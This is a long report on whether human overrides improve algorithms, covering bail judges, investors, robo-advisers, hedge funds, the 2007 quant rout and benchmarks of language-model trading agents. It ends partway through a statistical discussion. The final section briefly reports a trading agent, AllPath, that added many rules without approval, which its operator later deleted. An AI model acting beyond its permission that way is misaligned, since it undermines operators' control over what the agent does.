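The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics and demographics. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The best judges differed from the rest in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The researchers showed this by building a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the information that the first one used. The best judges did better than this imitation of themselves, so the extra information must have been helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation and would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual pattern.

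In a survey, the best judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little attention to the aggravating factors that court staff noted.

The weaker judges also became more likely to detain unrelated defendants, including low-risk ones, after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows their release rate falling by roughly 12 percentage points within two work periods. The best judges showed no such drop. An operator makes a similar mistake if she loses money on a fraud at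 one company and then refuses good trades in unrelated companies.

Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on these differences suggestive, and they don't know whether training would make a weak judge a good one. The most useful finding for an operator may be that the two groups looked so alike. Even if she has years of experience or rarely overrides her agent, she can't assume she belongs to the better group.

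### Do people make good supervisors?

The bail results fit a wider pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A person who forecasts worse than the AI can sometimes still improve its forecast if her view gets a small weight, but an override often gives her view all the weight. People may also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm just to look skilled to their employer.

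Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for it. He argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most research suggests people can't do so reliably. In his view, the policies also do harm by giving officials false confidence in bad algorithms and by shifting blame for the algorithms' failures to the low-level staff who are supposed to supervise them.

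Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. His argument is about government, but the point about blame also applies to brokers that make customers responsible for monitoring their AI agents, because a customer who can reject a trade may not be able to tell which trades to reject.

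The best bail judges are an exception to Green's pessimism, since they improved on the algorithm. They also strengthen his case for testing, because nobody could have picked them out by their experience or how often they intervened.

These findings don't justify running algorithms without supervision. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms listed for $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have known they were wrong. The studies of judges and buyers mostly measure ordinary disagreements about a forecast, so they provide little evidence about the value of stopping an obvious malfunction.

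### What carries over to markets

Trading overrides are easier to study than bail decisions in one respect, because an operator who refuses to buy a bank's shares can still look up their price a month later. To evaluate the veto, she also needs to save the order when the agent proposes it, since a language-model agent may not produce it again, and to estimate how the veto changed the agent's later orders.

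Overrides are harder to judge in trading because market results are noisy. When planners at the manufacturers made larger upward adjustments, they moved the forecast in the right direction 74% of the time. About 17 such adjustments would be enough to distinguish that record from chance with reasonable confidence, but the operator whose agent was right in 53% of their disagreements needed about 1,100 disagreements. The planner also finds out how much the company sold and can often ask why, while the operator sees a price that may have moved for reasons unrelated to her view of the company.

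Trading also differs from stocking car parts because other traders can adapt to an agent's behaviour, whereas a shop's forecast doesn't change how quickly drivers wear out their brakes. If the agent always buys when one moving average crosses another, other traders can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. The agent may then do worse than its historical tests suggested, which gives the operator a reason to intervene that the car-parts buyers didn't have. She still has to distinguish this decline from bad luck, and her own habits can become predictable too. If she and many other investors sell after every sharp fall, other traders can profit from that.

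The biggest difference may be that share prices already reflect much of what the public knows. A judge who notices a defendant's mental illness in the court file can make a better decision even if everyone else in the courtroom has read the same file. An investor who notices a problem in a company's accounts can't profit from it if the price has already fallen far enough, as may have happened with the bank's auditor.

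Investors can't rely on much of what made the car-parts buyers valuable. A supplier could tell the buyers which parts were selling, and they could act before the demand reached their stores. An investor who trades on a confidential tip like that from inside a company may be breaking the law. Once the company publishes the figures, she has to compete with everyone else who reads them.

The same goes for new products, where the buyers did best. The closest stock market equivalent is a newly listed company, which has little history for an agent to analyse. The operator may well know more about the company than her agent does, but to profit from an override she has to know something that the investors who set its share price have missed.

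## Do human overrides improve trading and investment results?

Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary investors lower their returns when they override an algorithm, though sometimes only slightly. The strongest contrary result comes from a simulation in which an expert trader made a losing strategy very profitable by choosing among its trades. None of this evidence comes from language-model agents, and little of it compares the same strategy with and without overrides.

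### Greenblatt's two kinds of account

In 2005, Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager, published a formula for picking shares. It ranks companies by how much profit they earn on their capital and how cheap their shares are relative to profit. His firm, Formula Investing, later offered clients two kinds of account that used the formula.

In an automatic account, the firm bought top-ranked shares and replaced them on a fixed schedule. In a self-managed account, clients picked shares from the same list and decided when to trade. The firm encouraged them to hold at least 20 shares and reminded them when to trade, but they could ignore this guidance.

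Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, reported the two-year returns after expenses. Alpha Architect (2014), an asset manager that favours investing by models, says the comparison ran from May 2009 through April 2011.

| Investment | Two-year return | What $100,000 became |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic accounts | 84.1% | $184,100 |
| Self-managed accounts | 59.4% | $159,400 |
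| S&P 500 index of large American companies | 62.7% | $162,700 |

Greenblatt blames four choices for the gap. Clients refused many of the shares that later rose most, because they had read about the companies' problems in the newspaper. Shares on the list were often cheap because of such news, so clients who rejected every company with a known problem rejected much of what the formula was designed to buy. The operator who vetoes a bank over its property loans may be making the same mistake.

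The other three choices concerned how much to invest. Many clients cut back after the formula lagged the market, or after their accounts lost money, even if the losses were smaller than the market's. They sold shares without replacing them, held more cash or stopped updating their portfolios. Many also bought more after a good period. Greenblatt compares them with investors in the best-performing mutual fund of the 2000s. The fund gained more than 18% a year, but the average dollar invested in it lost 11% a year because so many people left after bad periods.

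Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much each choice cost, and holding cash alone could explain the whole gap. A client who put 71% of her money into the automatic portfolio and left the rest in cash for two years would have earned about 59.4% without making any bad choices of shares. Holding cash would have reduced her losses in a falling market, but the market rose strongly over these two years. The comparison therefore can't show whether the clients chose shares badly.

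### Who chose to manage their own accounts

More than 90% of clients chose the automatic account, so the self-managed results come from an unusual minority. This matters less for estimating what that minority lost. The automatic accounts all followed the same plan, so a client's personality had little effect on the return. If the self-managed clients invested at the same time as the others, 84.1% is a reasonable estimate of what they would have earned by following the formula.

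It is much harder to say what the other 90% would have done with the same freedom. Some may have chosen the automatic account because they knew they would panic, and might have done even worse. Others may have been patient investors who would have left a self-managed account alone. To find out, the firm would have had to assign clients to accounts at random, as the car-parts retailer did with its stores.

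Timing could also have widened the gap. LeCompte's *Does the Magic Formula Produce Enchanting Returns?* compared the firm's record for automatic accounts with two index funds, one holding the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts and one holding smaller companies. The results were similar over 27 months, and the formula's early lead came entirely from the first month. A self-managed client who started a month late would have missed that lead without overriding anything. LeCompte also notes that the record includes some accounts that paid no advisory fee until the end of 2010.

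LeCompte's comparison casts doubt on Greenblatt's description of the formula as a "winning system", but it doesn't remove the gap between the two kinds of account, which is decent evidence that these clients did worse than the formula in a rising market. That evidence would be stronger if Greenblatt, whose firm sold the accounts, had also published how many there were and how widely their returns varied.

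Greenblatt's most quoted finding is that the best-performing self-managed client bought shares at the start and never traded again. He takes this as a sign that doing less is often better. But the client ignored the formula's schedule for replacing shares, so the result is not evidence for following the formula. The finding also rests on a single account, selected because it did best.

### A trader who improved a losing strategy

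Alpha Architect concludes from Greenblatt's comparison that experts who adjust a model's decisions make them worse. It also cites a 1984 study of brain damage, in which a formula classified 83.3% of patients correctly. Experienced clinicians improved from 58.3% to 75% when they saw the formula's results, but they were still less accurate than the formula alone.

Carlo Zarattini and Marios Stamatoudis reported a counterexample in 2024. They started with a simple strategy of buying shares that open well above the previous day's close, a jump that traders call a gap. Buying every such share lost money on average. Stamatoudis, an experienced trader, then looked at the price charts and chose which gaps to trade, and the strategy made money with his choices.

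LeCompte explains in *The Value of an Experienced Technician?* how the researchers guarded against hindsight. They used 9,794 gaps of more than 6% on the two main American exchanges from 2016 to 2023, and removed each company's name and industry, the dates, the news, and the exact prices and volumes. Stamatoudis saw only the shape of the share price over the previous two years. He saw the gaps in random order so that he couldn't follow the market's history from one chart to the next.

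Quantpedia's *Combining Discretionary and Algorithmic Trading* reports results in units of R, the amount a trade puts at risk. For a trader who buys at $100 and plans to sell if the price falls to $98, R is $2 and a profit of $8 is 4R.

| What Stamatoudis decided | Average result per trade |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the strategy bought every gap and set no stop | Loss of 0.25R after 8 days |
| Which gaps to trade, with fixed rules for the rest | Gain of 0.25R after 12 days |
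| Which gaps to trade, and how to manage each position | Gain of 0.80R after 4 days |

The first row uses a slightly different R, based on the share's typical daily movement, because those trades had no planned exit price. The second row also adds rules for when to buy and sell, so his choices don't account for the whole improvement over the first. But LeCompte reports that all six automated versions were unattractive, so better rules alone didn't make the strategy worth using.

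Stamatoudis chose about 18% of the gaps. When he also managed the positions, a simulated account that risked 0.25% of its value on each trade grew from $100,000 to more than $4 million in eight years. LeCompte puts the growth at 59.1% a year, with a maximum drawdown (the fall from the account's highest value) of 35%. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of returns, was high, at 1.70.

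The $4 million overstates what an operator could gain from vetoes. Stamatoudis used software to find possible trades, but he also chose entry prices, set stops and decided when to take profits. The gain of 0.25R is the fairer measure of what his selection achieved.

### How far the trader's result applies

The study tested one trader, Stamatoudis, who co-wrote it. *Unlocking the Hidden Language of Stocks* (2024) introduces him as a top performer in the 2023 US Investing Championship, with a return of 291%. His results show that an exceptional trader may be able to improve a poor strategy, but they provide little evidence of what a typical operator would do with a good one.

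Stamatoudis also writes that he has studied the history of the stock market "ticker by ticker", so he may have recognised some of the charts. A share that rose tenfold and then collapsed can be memorable even without its name. The researchers' precautions made recognition harder but couldn't rule it out.

The trades were also simulated, at a cost of one cent per share, which may be far too little for shares that have just jumped in price. Concretum Research (2026) warns in *Identifying Stocks to Fade* that such shares tend to be volatile and that many are thinly traded, so large orders can move the price. Concretum, which Zarattini founded, was testing bets against these shares, but buyers face the same thin market.

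Small differences in price add up over the 1,580 trades in LeCompte's summary. Suppose Stamatoudis paid 30 cents more for a $100 share than the simulation assumed and received 30 cents less when he sold it. With R at $2, he would make 0.3R less on the trade than simulated. If that happened on every trade, the account would reach roughly $1.2 million instead of $4 million, which would still be an excellent return of about 37% a year.

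A live trader would also have to make these decisions with real money and under the pressure of losing streaks, which the simulation removed by shuffling the trades. Greenblatt's clients made many of their costly choices after losses.

It is also unclear whether the strategy needed a human. The researchers compared Stamatoudis only with fairly simple rules, and he had no private information, only price charts that a computer could also analyse. Quantpedia says he was good at recognising patterns such as a share breaking out of the range in which it had traded for weeks or months. A statistical model trained on his choices might learn to recognise them too. If so, the best response would be to improve the agent, as Simons recommended, instead of having a person override it each day.

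*Beat the Market* (Zarattini and Aziz, 2024) states that Zarattini co-founded R-Candles, a tool for testing discretionary traders' decisions. Both of the study's authors therefore had an interest in showing that skilled traders' judgement is valuable. The precautions against hindsight make the study more credible than a trader's own account of his successes, but independent researchers would need to repeat it with more traders and real orders.

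### Investors who can overrule a robo-adviser

Robo-advisers are services that choose or manage a portfolio automatically. Many let customers reject the software's advice, so researchers can study overrides by ordinary savers.

*Do robots make us better investors?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an automated advice service that covered long-term savings plans at 770 firms and had more than 18,000 subscribers. The software recommended a mix of investments and sent an alert when the saver's portfolio moved too far from it. Savers could then accept, ignore or adapt the advice. They logged in more often after joining, so the service didn't make them less attentive.

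*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* estimates that these savers would have earned only slightly higher returns if the software had rebalanced their portfolios automatically. This estimate is close to a counterfactual record, which makes it more useful than Greenblatt's comparison of two groups of clients. It suggests that leaving people in control can cost them little in returns.

The low cost may reflect how little was at stake in each decision. Suppose a saver wants 60% of her money in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares rise by 20% while bonds stay flat, shares make up about 64% of her portfolio. If she ignores the alert to rebalance and shares then fall by 10%, her extra loss is only about 0.4% of her savings. If shares keep rising, she gains by ignoring the alert. The operator of a trading agent that makes large bets on single companies could lose far more by overriding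 it.

Investors on a peer-to-peer lending platform, where people lend money directly to borrowers, often got worse results when they changed how much they used a robo-adviser that helped them choose loans. Zheng, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, says in *New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) that they tended to make these changes in response to the robo-adviser's recent performance.

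Like Greenblatt's clients, the lenders changed course after good or bad periods. The savers responded to alerts about the mix of their portfolios, and those alerts brought them closer to the plan they had chosen. What prompts people to intervene may therefore matter as much as whether they can. This is only a plausible explanation, because the three groups also differed in what they invested in and how much freedom they had.

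It may also help to make following the algorithm the default. For *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) ran a ten-week experiment in which some investors received advice, others had a robo-adviser carry out its recommendations by default, and others invested on their own. In an early draft, they reported that investors with the default did significantly better than those who only received advice. The default means investors have to act to depart from the recommendations, whereas with advice alone they can do so by doing nothing.

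Customers may refuse to use an algorithm they can't override. In *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021) studied this problem with a three-week trading experiment in which only some participants could override the algorithm. A customer who makes a few bad overrides may still do better than one who rejects a good algorithm and trades alone.

Explaining the advice may not persuade people to follow it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with clients of a leading French robo-adviser. Some clients saw charts explaining their recommended level of risk, but overall the charts didn't make them more likely to accept it. The trial measured acceptance, so it can't show whether the clients who refused made a mistake.

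### Hedge funds run by people and by models

Hedge funds offer a much larger sample but only indirect evidence about overrides. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic funds, which follow a model's rules, with discretionary funds, in which people decide case by case. It used a database of more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014, including funds that had closed.

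The comparison covers macro funds, which trade broad markets such as currencies and bonds, and equity funds, which trade shares. Before adjustment for risk, systematic funds earned more than discretionary funds in the macro group but less in the equity group. After fees, all four types of fund beat short-term interest rates by 2.86% to 5.01% a year.

Harvey and colleagues then subtracted the returns that investors could have earned from well-known sources, such as holding shares and bonds or buying cheap companies. The last column below divides the remaining return by its volatility, because a fund can raise its return by taking bigger risks.

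| Type of fund | Risk-adjusted return per year | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The systematic funds have the higher ratio in both categories, by 0.14 and 0.09. With less than 19 years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.23, so luck could easily explain these gaps. Harvey and colleagues describe the performance as similar.

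The macro result also depends on the adjustment for risk. Macro funds tended to do well when markets moved sharply, and Harvey and colleagues adjusted their returns upward for that protection. The adjustment added 3.2 percentage points a year to the systematic funds' return but only 1.3 to the discretionary funds'. Without it, the systematic funds' lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.4.

All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, a large manager of systematic funds. They wanted to test whether investors were right to avoid such funds, and their data suggest that this distrust was unjustified. But the data don't show that managers should stop overriding their models. They classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", so a fund whose manager vetoed a few of the model's trades each week could easily have qualified.

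### Human and algorithmic day traders

In *Human vs. Machine*, Liaudinskas (2019) studied professional day traders on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. The exchange required its members to register separate accounts for people and for algorithms that traded without human involvement, so Liaudinskas could distinguish human trades from algorithmic ones.

One study found that the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long, was substantial among human traders and almost absent among algorithms. Only among the humans did the effect also change with the weather, which is hard to explain as a sensible trading strategy.

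Liaudinskas then calculated what would have happened if a trader had stopped trading at some point in the day and held the same positions for the next eight trading hours. On average, the human traders' positions would have lost €435, while the algorithms' would have gained €259. Both groups would have done better if they had sold all their losing positions just before stopping, and worse if they had sold all their winning ones.

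An operator with the same habit might block her agent from selling a share at a loss, or take a profit before the agent would. The Copenhagen study gives her a reason to be suspicious of such overrides. But the human traders in it were not supervising algorithms and may have used very different strategies from them, so the €694 difference between the two groups is not an estimate of what an override costs.

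### Why beating the human isn't enough

An operator who trades worse than her agent can still improve its results by overriding it. Suppose the agent would earn $20,000 from 1,000 trades, while the operator would earn $5,000 by trading alone. She vetoes 50 of the agent's trades and leaves the money in cash. Her vetoes raise the total to $22,000 if those trades would have lost an average of $40 each, but reduce it to $18,000 if they would have gained that much.

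She can't tell from the $20,000 or the $5,000 which of these happened, so she needs a record of what would have happened without her overrides. She would need it even if she were a better trader than the agent, because she could still veto the wrong trades.

An agent's past results may also include the benefits or costs of human intervention. If a firm switches off a failing algorithm, its record omits the losses it would have made the next day, so it looks better than it would have without supervision. If the algorithm would have recovered, the firm misses those gains. Harvey and colleagues' data cover the rout of August 2007, when some quantitative funds cut their models' positions. Those funds' returns for that month reflect both the models' trades and the managers' decisions.

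## What happened when funds cut their models' positions in August 2007?

During a rout in the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds cut the positions their models had chosen and then missed part of Friday's rebound. Most would probably have lost less if they had not overridden their models. But funds that had borrowed heavily couldn't be sure of surviving until Friday, and some were forced to sell.

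### The strategy the funds shared

Most of the worst-hit funds were "market-neutral". They bought shares they expected to do well and shorted an equal value of shares they expected to do badly (they borrowed and sold these, planning to buy them back for less). If the whole market fell, such a fund would gain on the shares it had shorted about what it lost on the shares it owned.

The funds keep their models secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. The weight on each share is

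w = −(1/N) × (R − Rm)

where R is the share's return yesterday, Rm is the average return of all the shares, and N is the number of shares. Suppose there are only four shares, which returned −4%, −1%, +1% and +4% yesterday. A fund with $100,000 on each side would buy $80,000 of the first and $20,000 of the second, and short $20,000 of the third and $80,000 of the fourth.

The strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves reverse, as they often do when someone in a hurry to buy or sell caused them. It loses money when the moves continue, especially during a forced sale that lasts several days, because yesterday's losers fall again and the strategy keeps buying them.

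Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to get rid of a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on American mortgages. Under this "unwind hypothesis", that firm's sales pushed down shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up shares they had shorted. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

*The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (Kane and Enos, 2008) explains that cutting positions by 10% in a volatile market is prudent for a single fund, but if every fund does it at once, they all suffer large losses because they own many of the same shares. Spreading money across different models gave little protection. The correlation between the returns on Kane and Enos's own portfolio and those of a simple short-term strategy rose from 18% between January and July to 84% in the first half of August.

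Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so their evidence for the unwind hypothesis is indirect, and they call the hypothesis tentative. But it explains why the losses began while other markets were calm and why much of the damage reversed within days. If the models had permanently stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to rebound.

### From Monday to Friday

The table shows the simulated strategy's returns before trading costs. The Monday figures are inferred from Khandani and Lo's total for the week. The last column shows the returns if the fund had borrowed enough to multiply every gain and loss by four.

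| Day | Basic return | Return with more borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | about +0.5% | about +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up with the same main title, used records of individual trades to time the selling. It found signs of a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. *Bitter Lawsuits. Epic Meltdowns. Vicious Arguments. Jim Simons’ Renaissance Made Him Billions* (Zuckerman, 2019) reports that real funds were losing money by that Monday afternoon. The simulation still gained that day, so it is only a rough guide to what happened to the funds.

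On Tuesday and Wednesday, the simulated strategy lost money even though the S&P 500 rose on both days. From Wednesday, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn some of their money, which would have made each sale move prices further. Kane and Enos's fund lost 4% that day and another 4% on Thursday. Before then, the standard deviation of its daily returns was about 0.2%.

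Khandani and Lo think most of the affected funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening, which added to that day's losses. The S&P 500 also fell nearly 3%. On Friday the simulated strategy recovered most of what it had lost. The forced selling may have ended, or new buyers may have noticed how far prices had moved for no good reason.

### Three operators

Suppose three operators each have $100,000 in the simulated strategy on Tuesday morning, with $100,000 of shares bought and $100,000 shorted. The first keeps the strategy running at full size. The second halves her positions at Wednesday's close, and the third closes everything on Thursday night. Ignoring trading costs, their accounts would be worth:

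| | Holds | Halves on Wednesday | Exits on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday night | $96,010 | $96,010 | $96,010 |
| Thursday night | $93,150 | $94,580 | $93,150 |
| Friday night | $99,070 | $97,540 | $93,150 |

Halving her positions saved the second operator $1,430 on Thursday but cost her $2,960 on Friday. The third operator did worst because she took all of the losses and missed the whole rebound.

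"Holding" here means letting the strategy keep trading. The strategy picks new shares every day, so Friday's gain came from positions based on Thursday's prices. An operator who halted it on Wednesday would have kept Wednesday's shares and couldn't have counted on the same rebound.

### The same week with borrowed money

The operators above have leverage of 2:1, which Khandani and Lo measure as the total value of the shares bought and shorted, divided by the fund's own money. Real funds had borrowed more because strategies of this kind had become less profitable. The simulated strategy's average return fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what the strategy had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

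At 8:1, each operator's $100,000 supports $400,000 of shares bought and $400,000 shorted:

| | Holds | Halves on Wednesday | Exits on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday night | $84,030 | $84,030 | $84,030 |
| Thursday night | $72,600 | $78,315 | $72,600 |
| Friday night | $96,270 | $90,150 | $72,600 |

Holding is still best if the lender allows it. The first operator's positions stay at $800,000 while her own money shrinks, so her leverage rises to 9.5:1 on Wednesday night and 11:1 on Thursday night. If her lender's limit is 10:1, she reaches it on Thursday, when she has $80,000 left. If the lender then sells everything, she ends the week with $80,000 at most.

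The operator who halved her positions stays well below the limit and finishes with $90,150. She does better than the operator who tried to hold, even though holding would have been the right decision for anyone who could hold to the end.

A more lenient lender might only require the first operator to return to 8:1 each evening. She would then have to sell some of her positions after every loss and would finish with about $92,600 instead of $96,270.

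### What the funds lost

Khandani and Lo cite press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in one week. Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%, and Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18% for the month by Wednesday 8 August.

These reports don't let us work out what the cuts cost. A fund may have lost 30% because it sold at the bottom or because it had borrowed more than its rivals. Some of the figures also cover different days. The Highbridge figure, for example, leaves out Thursday's losses and Friday's rebound.

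### Did Renaissance override its model?

Renaissance's Medallion fund lost about $1 billion, roughly a fifth of its value, in days. Simons later said the firm never overrode its computer, but published accounts disagree about what he did that week.

Bloomberg's 2016 profile *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that Renaissance executives were preparing to sell and were "on the verge of capitulating when the market rebounded", which implies they never sold. Bloomberg gives "Don't mess with the models" as the lesson they learned.

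Zuckerman's 2019 book reports that Renaissance sold. By Wednesday, one group of shares had fallen so far that the firm had to give its lenders more collateral. The model was adding to some positions, and Peter Brown, one of the executives behind share trading at Renaissance's Medallion fund, wanted to let it continue. Jim Simons, the firm's founder, told his colleagues, "Our job is to survive." He feared that if the losses grew, the banks would sell Medallion's holdings and lose money themselves, after which nobody would deal with the fund again.

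Medallion began selling on Thursday, and prices fell further as it did. It sold more on Friday morning, but prices held steady, and Simons ordered the selling to stop.

Brown, by then Renaissance's chief executive, gave his own account in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), which Kris quotes at length in *Notes from RenTec CEO Peter Brown on the GS Podcast*. Brown recalled losing the argument "three against one", after which the fund kept cutting its positions, but more slowly. He and Zuckerman differ on whether Robert Mercer, Brown's closest colleague, supported him, but they agree that the fund sold.

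Renaissance probably did override its model. Brown took part in the decision and had no obvious reason to make up a story in which he lost, although he was speaking 16 years later. Bloomberg relied on unnamed insiders, and Renaissance's executives declined to comment.

None of the three accounts includes the amount Medallion sold, so outsiders can't calculate what the override cost. One employee told Simons that the firm had given up "a lot of extra profit", and Simons replied that he would make the same decision again. Medallion's 85.9% gain in 2007 doesn't show whether the override was right, because nobody has published what the fund would have earned without the selling.

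Bloomberg's version still spread as a lesson for ordinary investors. The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* repeats "Don't mess with the models" and calls capitulation "always a wrong move" for most people. It accepts that Renaissance had to worry about survival because it used borrowed money. An investor who hasn't borrowed can wait out a fall that would force a leveraged fund to sell. But one quick rebound is not enough evidence that selling is always wrong, and Renaissance probably didn't behave as the story suggests.

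Brown drew a more useful lesson, that a fund should hold enough in reserve to keep its positions. He also said Renaissance still cuts back on rare occasions, when it thinks the model underestimates the risk from world events.

### Chosen and forced sales

The week is a limited test of human judgement because not every fund sold by choice. Khandani and Lo believe that some chose to sell, while others sold because they had broken limits set by their lenders. Some funds also had rules that required them to sell after losing a certain amount.

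A forced sale mostly reflects how much the fund had borrowed, and a sale triggered by an automatic loss limit reflects a decision someone made earlier, probably in a calmer market. Neither is evidence of how well people under stress judge when to override a model. Nobody has published how much of the selling was forced, automatic or chosen by managers at the time, so the whole missed rebound should not be blamed on nervous managers.

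Even Renaissance's decision is hard to classify. Simons chose to sell, but he did so to keep the banks from making a larger sale at a time and price he wouldn't control.

### What nobody knew on Wednesday

Brown wanted to hold because the model was predicting larger gains than he had ever seen, which suggested to him that other funds were dumping the same shares and that prices would recover. He was right, but nobody could see how much the other funds still had to sell. "How far can it go?" Simons wondered. For a fund that depended on its lenders, the answer mattered as much as whether prices would eventually recover.

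Khandani and Lo compare the episode with the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. After Russia defaulted on its bonds, the fund lost money and its lenders demanded more collateral. It had to sell holdings that few people wanted to buy, which caused more losses and more demands for collateral. The selling continued after the fund collapsed. In their follow-up, Khandani and Lo found signs that even in 2007, funds kept unwinding some slower strategies until the end of the year.

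The threshold for refusing a trade, G / (G + L), also applies to Thursday night's decision. Suppose the operator with 8:1 leverage expects either Friday's rebound or losses that wipe her out. By selling, she gives up a possible gain of $23,670 to protect the $72,600 she has left, so she should sell if she thinks the chance of ruin is above about 25%. If ruin would also cost her $200,000 in future profits, because nobody would lend to her again, the threshold falls to 8%. With a 10% chance of ruin, she should therefore hold if she would lose only the account, but sell if she would also lose those future profits.

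## What has been learned from AI agents trading under human review?

No one has yet shown that language-model agents can pick trades better than chance. The most detailed account of a human reviewing one comes from AllPath, a small system. Its operator vetoed two of the agent's first six proposals, later deleted many of the rules the agent had added without approval, and found faults that the automatic checks had missed. Nobody has published whether the vetoes made or lost money.

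### How the agents did in 2025

A fair test of a trading agent needs prices from after the model's training, because models memorize older ones. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how various shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. That memory would inflate an agent's results in a test on 2022 prices.

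Several groups therefore tested agents on fresh prices in 2025. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four recent months of trading in 20 large American companies. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models trade at live prices for 50 days, in American shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. In the Alpha Arena contest, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances.

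| Test | Period in 2025 | Buying and holding | Worst and best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, American shares | 3 March to 30 June | +0.4% | −2.8% to +2.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, American shares | 18 August to 24 October | – | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | 18 August to 24 October | – | −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, American shares | 1 October to 7 November | +1.9% | −0.1% to +9.6% |
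| Fan and colleagues, Chinese shares | 1 October to 7 November | +1.7% | −3.9% to +1.3% |
| Fan and colleagues, crypto | 1 to 14 November | −14.3% | −18.6% to −12.2% |
| Alpha Arena, crypto | Ended 3 November | – | −58.7% to +22.3% |

*StockBench* reports in its abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but in its results eight of the 13 models beat it before trading costs. Three of the six agents in *AI-Trader* beat a fund of Nasdaq shares, none beat the Chinese index, and one beat the crypto index. The Alpha Arena models together lost about 30% of their money.

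In *LiveTradeBench*, success in one market didn't carry over to another. GPT-4.1 earned the most on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket, where 17 of the 21 models lost money. A model's popularity with chatbot users was almost unrelated to its return on shares.

The same agent could also make a good decision and a poor one within weeks. Fan and colleagues report that on 10 October, an agent running on DeepSeek found news of threatened American tariffs on China and cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, which spared it part of the Nasdaq's fall of more than 3%. Two weeks later, it relied on a single unverified article, held defensive Chinese shares and missed a rally.

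### Why a few weeks can't establish skill

The best result in the *AI-Trader* test looks impressive. MiniMax-M2 beat the Nasdaq fund by 7.7 percentage points in 28 trading days. But its returns were volatile, at about 25% a year against 17% for the fund. If the two had a correlation of 0.8, the yearly volatility of the gap between them would be

√(25.4² + 17.2² − 2 × 0.8 × 25.4 × 17.2) ≈ 15.6%

Volatility grows with the square root of time, and 28 days is a ninth of a trading year, so luck alone would typically put the agent and the fund about 5.2 points apart. The actual lead was 7.7 points, or 1.5 times that. If six agents had no skill and independent luck of this size, the best of them would lead by at least 7.7 points about a third of the time.

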